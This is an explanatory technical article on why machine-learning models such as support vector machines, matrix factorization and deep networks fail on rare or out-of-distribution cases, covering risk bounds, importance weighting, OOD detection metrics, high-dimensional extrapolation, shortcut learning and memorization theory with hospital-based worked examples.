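# Why support vector machines, matrix factorization and deep networks fail on exceptional cases, and how such cases can be detected

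## What is an exceptional case, and what does training guarantee about it?

Supervised machine learning builds a prediction rule, called a model, from examples that each pair an input with its correct answer. Training adjusts the model until its answers on the examples come close to the correct ones. Designers usually report how often a model is right. That figure can be high even when the model fails on an *exceptional case*, which is an input that is rare in the training data or absent from it.

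Suppose a hospital wants to tell pneumonia from heart failure in adults who arrive short of breath. It gathers 10,000 past records, each listing a few dozen quantities, such as age, temperature and blood pressure (the *input features*), and the doctors' final diagnosis. Which patients end up in the records depends on who lives nearby, who falls ill and whom other doctors refer. The *training distribution* describes how likely this process is to produce each possible record. Its *support* is the region of inputs to which it gives any probability. The hospital admits only adults, so a six-year-old lies outside the support.

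### What the guarantee covers

A *loss* measures how wrong a single prediction is; the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The hospital cares about the risk, which is the average loss over all the patients the distribution could produce. Because it doesn't know the distribution, it can only compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over its 10,000 training records. *Empirical risk minimization* picks the model with the lowest empirical risk from some class of candidates.

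Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, work out when this substitution is safe. They assume that every training example comes independently from one and the same distribution. For a single model fixed in advance, the average of *m* independent losses between 0 and 1 then settles near the true risk: the chance of a gap larger than ε is at most 2exp(−2*m*ε²), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. But training picks its model after looking at the data, so the bound has to hold for all the candidates at once. Adding up the chances of failure over a class *H* of |*H*| candidates multiplies the bound by |*H*|. Solving for the gap gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every candidate *h* satisfies

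$$L_D(h) \;\le\; L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $L_D$ is the risk and $L_S$ the empirical risk. With a million candidates, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.03. A model that errs on 2% of the records will therefore err on at most about 5% of future patients from the same distribution. The δ allows for bad luck in the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example is an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty and a visitor happens to try only bad ones. Classes with infinitely many candidates need a different measure of size in place of |*H*|, but the guarantee keeps its form.

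Both risks in the formula are averages, which limits what it can guarantee. If heart failure in patients under 25 makes up 1% of admissions, a model that misses every such case adds one percentage point to its error, and the bound still holds. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. A doctor tells each patient to expect a drop in blood pressure within some range, and the ranges are right for 95% of all patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

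Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can give each patient a useful guarantee of their own. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that, when the input features vary continuously, any method that guarantees 95% coverage at every individual input must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because no finite sample can rule out a jump in the relation between features and outcome at exactly this patient's values. Barber and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population requires very wide ranges, essentially as wide as those needed for 99.5% coverage overall.

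A method can offer some assurance about an individual patient by making an assumption, for instance that similar patients have similar outcomes, or by settling for a weaker guarantee. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several such compromises. One method gives its guarantee for a randomly perturbed neighbour of the patient. Another assumes that its misfit scores follow a mixture distribution. Any assurance about a single unusual patient therefore depends on an assumption that cannot be verified from the training data alone.

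Training guarantees even less about cases outside the support of the data distribution. If the distribution contains only adults, two models that agree on every adult but disagree on every child have the same empirical risk and the same risk, so the training objective does not distinguish between them.

### Why reweighting does not repair it

One remedy is *importance weighting*, which counts some training examples more than others. Suppose the hospital lends its model to a second hospital with older patients. People over 80 make up 5% of admissions at the first and 20% at the second, so each of their records should count four times. In general, an example with input *x* gets the weight p_test(*x*)/p_train(*x*), where p_train and p_test are the probability densities of *x* during training and in use. Averaging the weighted loss over the training distribution gives the average loss over the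 test distribution, because the average multiplies by p_train, which cancels the denominator. The method requires the relation between symptoms and diagnosis to be the same at both hospitals.

The cancellation also requires p_train(*x*) to be above zero wherever p_test(*x*) is, a condition that *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states explicitly. If only the second hospital admits children, their weight is a positive number divided by zero, which has no finite value. The training data also contain no children's records to weight.

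*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the training support covers the test support, the weighted average equals the true risk for every model. When part of the test support lies outside the training support, the weighted average omits the loss on that part, so it is too low for every model (provided the loss is always positive, as the usual one for neural networks is). Minimizing it may then pick a poor model, but a small experiment in the paper shows that this does not always happen. The researchers scattered red and blue points over four squares and trained on the left two squares only, with one extra labelled point from each of the four. Importance weighting did well in one version of the problem and failed completely in another. Their own method succeeded in both because it trains directly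 on the labelled points from outside the training support, which provide information about the missing region that no weighting of the old data could supply.

Even where p_train is above zero, a small value makes the weights large, so a few records, or even one, can dominate the result. The weights can also have no upper limit when every test input lies inside the training support. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give an example in which the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the test density is −log(*x*), which grows without bound as *x* approaches 0. They cap the estimated weights at a level that depends on the sample size, and prove that the resulting predictions converge at close to the best possible rate, given enough unlabelled inputs from both distributions and limits on how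 extreme the true weights are. Reweighting is therefore a sound correction for groups that the training data under-represent, but it cannot correct for groups the data omit, because they have no records to reweight.

### Three kinds of model

Support vector machines, matrix factorization and deep networks all minimize an average loss over training examples, usually with a penalty on large coefficients. They differ in the formula that turns an input into a prediction.

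The *support vector machine*, which Cortes and Vapnik (1995) introduced in its modern form in *Support-Vector Networks*, separates two classes. Each patient is a point in a space with one axis per feature. If a flat boundary can separate the pneumonia points from the heart-failure points, infinitely many can, and the support vector machine uses the one with the widest margin, the empty strip between the classes. Real classes overlap, so training uses the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − *y*ŷ), where *y* is +1 or −1 for the two classes and ŷ is the model's score. For a patient with *y* = +1, a score of 1.5 gives a loss of 0, a score of 0.3 gives 0.7, and a score of −2 gives 3. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains that, when the classes are separable, only the training points on the edge of the margin determine the boundary. These points are called support vectors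 (the name is unrelated to the support of a distribution). To get curved boundaries, Cortes and Vapnik map the inputs into a space with very many dimensions and draw a flat boundary there. A *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, makes the explicit mapping unnecessary. The score for a new patient becomes a weighted sum of similarities to the support vectors, plus a constant. How this sum behaves far from all the support vectors depends on the kernel.

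*Matrix factorization* fills in the missing cells of a table. A film service's table has a row for each viewer, a column for each film, and ratings in a small fraction of the cells. The method gives each viewer and each film a short vector of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, a viewer with vector (2, 1) and a film with vector (1.5, 1) give a predicted rating of 4. Training adjusts the vectors to minimize the squared error over the filled cells. With 1,000 viewers, 500 films and vectors of length 10, the method describes 500,000 cells with 15,000 numbers, which works only if tastes follow a few common patterns. The training distribution here is the process by which viewers come to rate films. If a viewer has rated nothing, there are no ratings to fit their vector to.

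A *deep network* passes the input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and then applies a simple non-linear function. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a deep classifier as two steps. The first computes the *representation*, the numbers in the last layer before the output. The second turns the representation into one *logit*, or raw score, per class. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. With two classes, logits of 2 for pneumonia and 0 for heart failure become probabilities of about 88% and 12%. The probabilities of the training classes add up to 100% for every input, including inputs far beyond the range of the training data.

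### Four meanings of "outlier"

People use the word "outlier" for at least four situations, and each calls for a different response. All four can occur at the hospital.

A hospital clerk creates a *corrupted record* by typing a Fahrenheit temperature of 101 into a column that holds degrees Celsius. Empirical risk minimization gives this record the same weight as any other in the training set, so the hospital should correct or delete it before training.

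Suppose one patient's temperature is mistyped as 101 °C, and another patient is a 22-year-old with heart failure whose record is correct but resembles few others. The second record is a *rare but valid case*, and deleting it would throw away some of the little evidence there is about young patients. In statistics, both records are outliers because they lie far from most of the data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines outlier detection as the search, within a complete dataset, for points that differ markedly from the majority, and lists dataset cleaning among its uses. Distance from the majority cannot by itself distinguish the typing error from the valid case; someone has to know that no living person has a temperature of 101 °C.

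The second hospital, with its older patients, is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the rule linking input to correct answer is assumed to stay the same. These patients are *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning they come from a different process than the training examples, even though a given 85-year-old could have been a patient at either hospital. If the second hospital's laboratory uses a blood test that reads higher for the same blood, an identical record can call for a different diagnosis. The rule has then changed too, so this is no longer covariate shift.

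Finally, a patient arrives whose breathlessness comes from a blood clot in the lung. The model was trained to diagnose only pneumonia and heart failure. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines *semantic shift* as the appearance of classes that were not seen during training, which is the case here. Her measurements may look ordinary, but any diagnosis the model predicts will be wrong because the correct one is not among its possible outputs.

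### Predicting well and detecting

The hospital would like the model to keep diagnosing the older patients correctly. With the blood clot, the best it can hope for is *abstention*, where the system declines to predict and passes the case to a doctor. Abstention requires something to detect that the case is unusual. A system can predict well on unusual inputs without being able to detect them, and vice versa.

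Whether a model should handle inputs changed by covariate shift or reject them depends on the stakes. Yang and colleagues note that most image classifiers should handle changes of style or setting and reject only new classes, but that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, designers may prefer a model that rejects anything outside its training distribution. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods for detecting new classes relied heavily on covariate shift, so they tended to reject images of familiar classes that looked different. At the second hospital, such a detector would reject many older patients whom the model could have diagnosed correctly.

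Most detectors compute an *OOD score* for each input and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually report two figures for these detectors. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate". Yang and colleagues describe the convention behind this name, which treats normal inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is a missed OOD input rather than a false alarm.

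Suppose 20 normal patients have OOD scores of 1, 2, 3, …, 20, and five patients with blood clots have scores of 8.5, 15.5, 19.5, 24 and 30. There are 100 ways to pair a clot patient with a normal one. The clot patient has the higher score in 8 + 15 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 82 of them, so the AUROC is 0.82. A threshold of 19 accepts 19 of the 20 normal patients, which is 95%. It also accepts two of the five clot patients, those at 8.5 and 15.5, so the FPR95 is 40%.

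Two detectors can have similar AUROCs but very different FPR95s. If a second detector gave all five clot patients a score of 16.5, its AUROC would be 0.80, almost the same as before, but its FPR95 would be 100%, because it would miss all five patients at the threshold of 19.

Neither figure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 10 of the next 10,000 patients have a clot and the first detector performs as it did in the example. It flags 6 of those 10 and about 500 of the other patients, so roughly one alarm in 80 is real.

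## Why are unusual cases so common when inputs have many features?

Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used the records of 4,063 men from a 1950 survey of US Air Force flying personnel to find out how many were close to average in body size. He picked ten measurements that matter for clothing, such as height, chest circumference and sleeve length. A man counted as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that holds roughly the middle 25 to 30% of the men. (The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean.) Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were approximately average in height. Of these, 302 were also approximately average in chest circumference, and 143 of those were approximately average in sleeve length too. Only 28 men were approximately average on the first five measurements, two on the first nine,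 and none on all ten.

The numbers fell so fast because the shares of men who passed each measurement multiply. If the measurements were independent, about one man in 350,000 would pass all ten. They aren't independent, since tall men tend to have long arms, so the numbers fell more slowly than that. After five steps 28 men were left, compared with about 6 if the measurements had been independent. *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with a slightly wider band. Three of 6,068 US military personnel passed all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians did. Independence would predict fewer than 0.04 people in the military group, but three is still only about one in 2,000.

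A fairer test counts only extreme values, because a model has plenty of records from just outside a narrow middle band. Suppose the hospital records 50 independent features and treats a value as ordinary if it lies in the central 98% for that feature. About 36% of patients (0.98^50) would have ordinary values for all 50 features, and the other 64% would have at least one extreme value. With 200 features, 98% of patients would have at least one.

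A single extreme value may not matter much, because about 200 of the 10,000 training records are extreme on the same feature. Combinations of extreme values are harder to learn from. About 8% of patients have three or more extreme values, but for any particular three features, the records contain on average only 0.08 patients who are extreme on all of them (10,000 × 0.02³). If the diagnosis depends on how those three features interact, the model will usually have no example to learn from.

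### Outside the convex hull

A patient can also be unusual without a single extreme value. Suppose a blood marker of heart strain normally rises with age. A 22-year-old with the marker level of an 80-year-old has a common age and a common marker level, but the marker level minus some multiple of age may be higher than in any training record. If any weighted sum of a patient's features falls outside the range found in the training records, the patient lies outside the *convex hull* of the training data, which is the smallest region that contains all the training points and has no dents or holes. For points on a flat sheet, a rubber band stretched around them traces the hull's edge. Many features allow a vast number of weighted sums, so a new patient has many ways to fall outside the hull.

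Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as prediction outside it. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions (one for each feature), models almost always extrapolate. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made the point more briefly, noting that in many dimensions, most of a shape's volume lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, for instance, 63% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius.

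In *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019) prove that if training points are spread evenly through a ball with *d* dimensions, then for large *d* it takes about (*d*/2)^(*d*/2) of them to enclose just 37% of the ball. For 100 dimensions that is about 10^85 points. Balestriero and colleagues put the threshold for enclosing a new point near 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, citing the mathematicians Bárány and Füredi. But Bárány and Füredi's theorem gives the size a sample can reach before at least one of its points probably lies inside the hull of the others. That size is about 2^(*d*/2), or 10^15 points for 100 dimensions. The correction strengthens the argument of Balestriero and colleagues, because enclosing a new point takes far more training points than they estimated.

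When features follow independent bell curves, fewer points are enough, though the number still grows exponentially with the number of features. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives a threshold of about e^(*d*/2) for *d* features, which is 22,000 points for 20 features and 5 × 10^21 for 100. By this formula, which is only rough when *d* is small, the hospital's 10,000 records are enough for about 18 features.

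Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues tested MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (about a million larger photographs), and found that the share of test images inside the training hull fell towards zero as they included more pixels. They found the same pattern inside ResNet-18, an image network trained on ImageNet that describes each image with 512 numbers. When they used 10 of these numbers, picked at random, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

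Networks like this one classify most test images correctly, so being outside the hull is a poor predictor of error. The same holds for chemistry models that predict how atoms interact. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (2021) found that nearly all their predictions on widely used datasets fall outside the training hull. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) notes that a hull test in many dimensions classifies most inputs as out-of-distribution. The hospital could not use such a test to pick out the 22-year-old, because the test would flag nearly everyone else too.

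### How distance hides an exception

The hospital could measure how far a patient lies from the mean instead of checking whether the patient is outside the hull. Suppose *d* independent features each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance from the mean is the sum of the *d* squared values. Each squared value has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean *d* and standard deviation √(2*d*).

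Shifting one feature by 3 units would make it a clear exception on its own. Its squared value becomes (*z* + 3)² = *z*² + 6*z* + 9, and since *z* averages 0, the shift adds 9 to the squared distance on average. This increase stays the same as more features are added, but the ordinary variation in the squared distance grows.

| Independent features | Average squared distance | Standard deviation | Shift of 9, in standard deviations | AUROC of the distance |
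|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 100 | 14 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

With 1,000 features, distance separates the shifted patient from an ordinary one barely better than chance. A check on the shifted feature alone would have an AUROC of 0.97 regardless of how many other features there are, but the hospital would have to know in advance which feature to check. Checking all 1,000 separately would flag almost everyone unless the limits were very wide. To keep false alarms at 1% of patients overall, each limit has to be about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the shifted value exceeds that only about 8% of the time.

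Distance from the mean is much more sensitive to small differences in every feature than to a large difference in one. If a second hospital's instruments all read 0.3 standard deviations too high, the squared distance over 1,000 features rises by 90, which is 2 standard deviations of the squared distance itself. A harmless difference in calibration can therefore move a patient further from the mean than one dangerously abnormal value.

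Distances between patients also become nearly equal, an effect known as *distance concentration*. With 1,000 such features, a typical new patient lies about 41 units from the nearest of 10,000 records and about 48 from the farthest, so the nearest record is hardly more similar to the patient than any other.

A detector that flags only low probability density has a different weakness, because it accepts patients who are unusually close to the mean. For these bell-curve features, density is highest at the exact mean, and with 1,000 features it is e^500 times higher there than at a typical patient. Yet almost no patients are near the mean, because the region around it has so little volume. Nearly all lie at a distance of about 32 from it, give or take 1 or 2. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) mentions this concentration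 on a sphere as an example of how two-dimensional drawings mislead. A patient with exactly average values on all 1,000 features would have the highest possible density but would resemble nobody in the records, much like Daniels's average man.

### Real data vary in fewer directions

These calculations assume independent features, but real features are rarely independent. Body measurements tend to rise and fall together, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. So a dataset's *intrinsic dimension*, the number of variables needed to describe how its points vary, can be far smaller than its number of features. This is the main objection to the claim that models always extrapolate.

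In one simulation by Balestriero and colleagues, the data lie along a single bent line, so one variable describes them completely. The number of training points needed to enclose a new point in their convex hull still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions through which the line bends. For example, a new point on an arc between two training points does not lie on the straight line that joins them, so it is outside their hull, even though its value of the one variable is between theirs.

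In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) therefore looked for coordinates that follow the curve. He trained small networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR. Each network represented an image with 128 numbers. He then trained an *autoencoder*, a second network that compresses its input to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, and passed the rebuilt representation to the original classifier. Eight numbers, and in some cases four, were enough to keep the classifier about as accurate as before. In these new coordinates, the vast majority of test images lay inside the training hull. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides are probably right, because a prediction can be extrapolation in the original space and close to interpolation along the curved surface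 where the data lie.

Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether the hull matters for accuracy. When he compressed to 16 numbers, only about half of the test images were inside the hull, so he could compare the two groups. Distance to the nearest training image predicted errors, but hull membership did not do so reliably. An image inside the hull but far from any training image was more likely to be misclassified, while one just outside the hull but close to a training image was likely to be classified correctly. For some measures of distance, this pattern did not hold in his weakest networks. His test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the experiment shows how errors vary among ordinary new cases, not what happens with a new kind of input.

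Distance also partly predicts error on other data. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) searched for formulas that fit data, and found that errors were larger where training points were sparse and for inputs farther from the centre of the training data. In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026), the tenth of samples farthest from any training sample accounted for about 16% of the total error. A random tenth would account for 10%, and the tenth with the largest errors accounted for 40%. Distance identified some of the bad predictions in this study but missed most.

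The claim that high-dimensional prediction is always extrapolation is therefore true if extrapolation means predicting outside the convex hull of the training data, but designers can learn little about errors from it. The counting argument still holds if *d* is the number of independent directions in which the data vary rather than the number of features. If 1,000 features vary in only ten such directions, a 3-unit shift along one of them raises the squared distance by 2 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 if all 1,000 features varied independently.

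An exceptional case may instead differ in a direction in which the training data hardly vary. If a man's left arm is 10 cm longer than his right, each length may still be ordinary on its own. A summary that keeps only the main directions of variation would include his average arm length but lose the difference. A distance measure that accounts for how little the two lengths normally differ would flag him, so correlation between features can also make an exception easier to find.

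Networks can discard useful directions in a similar way. Bonnasse-Gahot found that his more accurate networks had representations with a lower intrinsic dimension. Chou and colleagues used a different measure of dimension, computed for each class. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the representations could separate classes that the networks had never seen. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely on the new classes, and those with lower-dimensional representations tended to do worse. The pattern also held for published ImageNet networks that come in two versions. The older version did better on new data, despite its lower ImageNet accuracy, when it had the higher dimension and also scored higher on a second geometric measure. Chou and colleagues interpret this as overspecialization, in which the network keeps what distinguishes its training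 classes and loses information that it would need for unfamiliar ones.

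## Why does training neglect rare cases that are in the data?

Suppose one type of patient makes up 1 in 10,000 admissions, so a hospital's 10,000 records contain about one of them. A model that is wrong about every such patient loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. An ordinary test would not reveal this loss, because the measured accuracy of a 95% accurate model varies by chance by about 0.2 points between samples of 10,000 new patients, which is twenty times as much.

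If there are 500 types this rare, together they make up 5% of patients, and a model that gets all of them wrong can still be 95% accurate.

A small model often cannot fit a rare record without misclassifying some common ones, so minimizing the average loss leaves the rare record misclassified. A large network has enough weights to fit every record, but it tends to fit the rare ones late in training.

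### Why large networks fit rare cases late

Classification networks usually train on the *cross-entropy loss*, which is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. At the start, a network with two classes gives each about 50%, so every record has a loss of about 0.69, and the rare patient accounts for one ten-thousandth of the total. Training then reduces the loss mainly by fitting patterns that many records share. Suppose the common records reach a loss of 0.001 each (*p* = 99.9%) while the rare patient has a loss of 5 (*p* = 0.7%). The 9,999 common records then have a combined loss of about 10, so the rare patient's 5 is a third of the total.

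This share somewhat overstates the rare patient's influence, because training adjusts the weights according to the slope of the loss. The slope with respect to the correct answer's logit has size 1 − *p*, which is 0.001 for a common record and 0.993 for the rare one. By this measure, the rare patient accounts for about 9% of the total, up from 0.01% at the start. On either measure, the rare record has little influence until the network fits nearly everything else.

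Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset, Waterbirds, that shows the effect. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images, or 1.2%. The test set contains as many waterbirds on land as on water, so the researchers have enough exceptions to measure. To compute average accuracy, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training images. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

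The table gives their results for ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss.

| Ordinary training on Waterbirds | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images | Average, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after a few passes through the data | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Continued until the network fits every image | 100% | 60.0% | 97.3% |

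When training was stopped early, the network was already 93.8% accurate on average but misclassified nearly all of the worst group. The strong penalty prevents the network from fitting every image, and with ordinary training it then has low accuracy on the worst group. Without that penalty, the network eventually fits every training image but still misclassifies 40% of new images from the worst group.

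The size of this gap depends on the training set-up. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 98.1% accuracy on average and 70.7% for the worst group, also with ordinary training. A gap can also persist when the rare group has many examples. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognize hair colour in 162,770 photographs of celebrities. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 photographs. The network fitted practically all the training photographs and was 94.8% accurate on average, but only 41.1% on the worst group.

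### Why fitting an example need not teach a rule

When records have many features, nearly every record scores higher than all the others on some weighted sum of its features, and a model can fit that record by changing its predictions only where the sum is high. For the 22-year-old with heart failure, the sum might combine age with the marker of heart strain, and the model would then also recognize the next such patient. But it might instead combine her height, potassium level and hour of admission, which would fit her record equally well but would not help the model recognize the next such patient.

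The solution a network reaches depends partly on what it has learned before. A *shortcut* is a feature that gives the right answer for most training cases but does not determine the right answer. On Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right answer for 95% of the training images. Networks tend to use simple, conspicuous patterns before complex ones, which is called *simplicity bias*. Once a network classifies by background, only 5% of the images still have a high loss, and the network can fit those one by one without learning what distinguishes a gull from a crow.

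Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, found a similar process in medical images. They took colour photographs of stained slices of prostate tissue and made infrared images of the same slices, recording how strongly each point absorbs light in ten bands. The infrared images contain more chemical information, but networks trained to detect tumours in them were 76.4% accurate on new patients, compared with 83.9% for the stained tissue. The margins of error on these accuracies overlap slightly, but those on the AUROC for telling tumour from healthy tissue (0.83 for infrared and 0.91 for stained) do not.

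The infrared images did contain the necessary information. When Oh and colleagues used another network to convert them into imitation photographs of stained tissue, a classifier trained on the results was 83.2% accurate. They also retrained the infrared networks after replacing each image with its average spectrum, which removes all shapes and textures. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, whereas the same treatment lowered the stained-tissue networks' accuracy by more than 20 points. The infrared networks had evidently learned little from shape that helped with new patients.

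Oh and colleagues explain this by simplicity bias. The average spectrum alone is enough to classify about 83% of the infrared training images correctly, so few images remain that require the network to learn shapes. The colours of stained tissue are less informative, so a network has to learn more than colour. Two further tests support the explanation. On harder training images, the stained-tissue networks relied more on texture and fine detail, while the infrared networks kept relying on colour. And when the researchers trained a separate network on each infrared band, the networks trained on more informative bands used less fine detail.

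This spectrum is a real sign of cancer, unlike the background of a bird photograph, so a feature can be valid and still prevent a network from learning what it needs for exceptions. The exceptions here included tumours that filled only a small part of an image, which the infrared networks missed much more often than the stained-tissue networks did. Compressing the ten bands to three did not improve accuracy, so the number of bands was not the cause. General-purpose remedies, including several that give more weight to hard examples, added at most 4 points, about half of what was needed to match stained tissue. The study covers one organ and one task, so it does not show how common the problem is in other scientific imaging.

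### When memorizing helps

Memorizing rare examples can help a network classify new ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy on new images from the worst group was 6.7% when training stopped early and 60.0% after the network had fitted every training image. The gain was smaller for the celebrity photographs, from 25.0% to 41.1%, and there was none in a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

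Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theory of when memorizing helps. He defines how much a training method memorizes an example as the probability that the trained model gets it right when the example is in the training data, minus that probability when it is left out. If the network diagnoses the 22-year-old correctly 95% of the time with her record and 15% without it, her memorization score is 0.8.

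Feldman assumes that the data consist of many types of case, and that a model can predict poorly for a type until it has an example of it. The frequencies of the types have a *long tail*, meaning that rare types together make up a large share of cases. Now consider a type that occurs exactly once among *n* training examples. It may make up about 1/*n* of all cases, so that learning its answer prevents a worthwhile number of future errors. Or it may be so rare that it will practically never recur. A single example cannot reveal which of these is true, so a method that wants the benefit of the former has to memorize the latter too. Feldman proves that, on average,

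$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{once-seen examples the model gets wrong})$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected share of future cases that belong to a type, given that the type occurred once in training.

His example has 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the *i*-th most common type is proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples belong to types that occur only once, and $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/*n*. A model that learned nothing from these examples would have about 8 percentage points more error (17% × 0.47), or about 7 if there were ten equally common classes and it guessed right a tenth of the time. The lowest possible error is about 15%, so a model that didn't memorize these examples would have an error of about 22%.

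The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. When the label of an example seen only once is more likely right than wrong, the best policy is to fit it, even though some of these labels are wrong. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorizing can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far theoretical results of this kind apply to typical datasets.

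Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Because leaving out each example in turn would have required millions of training runs, they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), each on a random 70% of the data. For every training image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

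About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them all reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random. Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one memorized training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an effect that large.

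On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images. When they removed the training images in these pairs and retrained, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy. The removed images had therefore helped with the few test images that resembled them and hardly at all with the rest, as the theory predicts. Part of the effect comes from how the datasets were collected, because the strongest pairs, fewer than a fifth of the total, were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

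Methods that limit memorization should therefore harm rare types most. One such method is *differentially private* training, which protects privacy by limiting how much any single record can affect the model. Feldman cites a network that read house numbers with 82.7% accuracy when trained this way and 92.8% when trained without privacy protection. Feldman also cites work in which less common groups lost more accuracy. But hard examples can also lower accuracy. When Oh and colleagues removed the hardest 5% of their infrared training images, test accuracy rose by 2.4 points, which they attribute to removing misleading patterns.

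Memorizing an example might also help a model with other types of cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare features that it has memorized separately. If so, memorizing one patient with a rare blood disorder and another with a rare heart defect could help it with a patient who has both.

### How many future cases are of a type never seen?

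Memorizing cannot help with a type that has no training example. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the share of future cases that belong to such types. It is the number of types with exactly one training example, divided by the total number of training examples.

Suppose the hospital sorts its 10,000 records by each patient's combination of illnesses, and 300 combinations occur exactly once. The estimate is 300/10,000, or 3%, so about 30 of the next 1,000 patients will have a combination that is not in the records. The estimate works because a new patient is in nearly the same position as a record removed from the 10,000. The removed record's combination is missing from the other 9,999 exactly when it occurred only once, which is true of 3% of the records.

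*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the estimate is at most about 0.62/*n*. For 10,000 records, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points. When the true share is very small, the estimate can still be wrong by a large factor. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method avoids this for every distribution.

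The estimate also depends on how finely the hospital divides its patients. If it sorted them by exact laboratory values, every record would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. The estimate covers only patients from the same source as the records, so it doesn't apply to the children at the second hospital.

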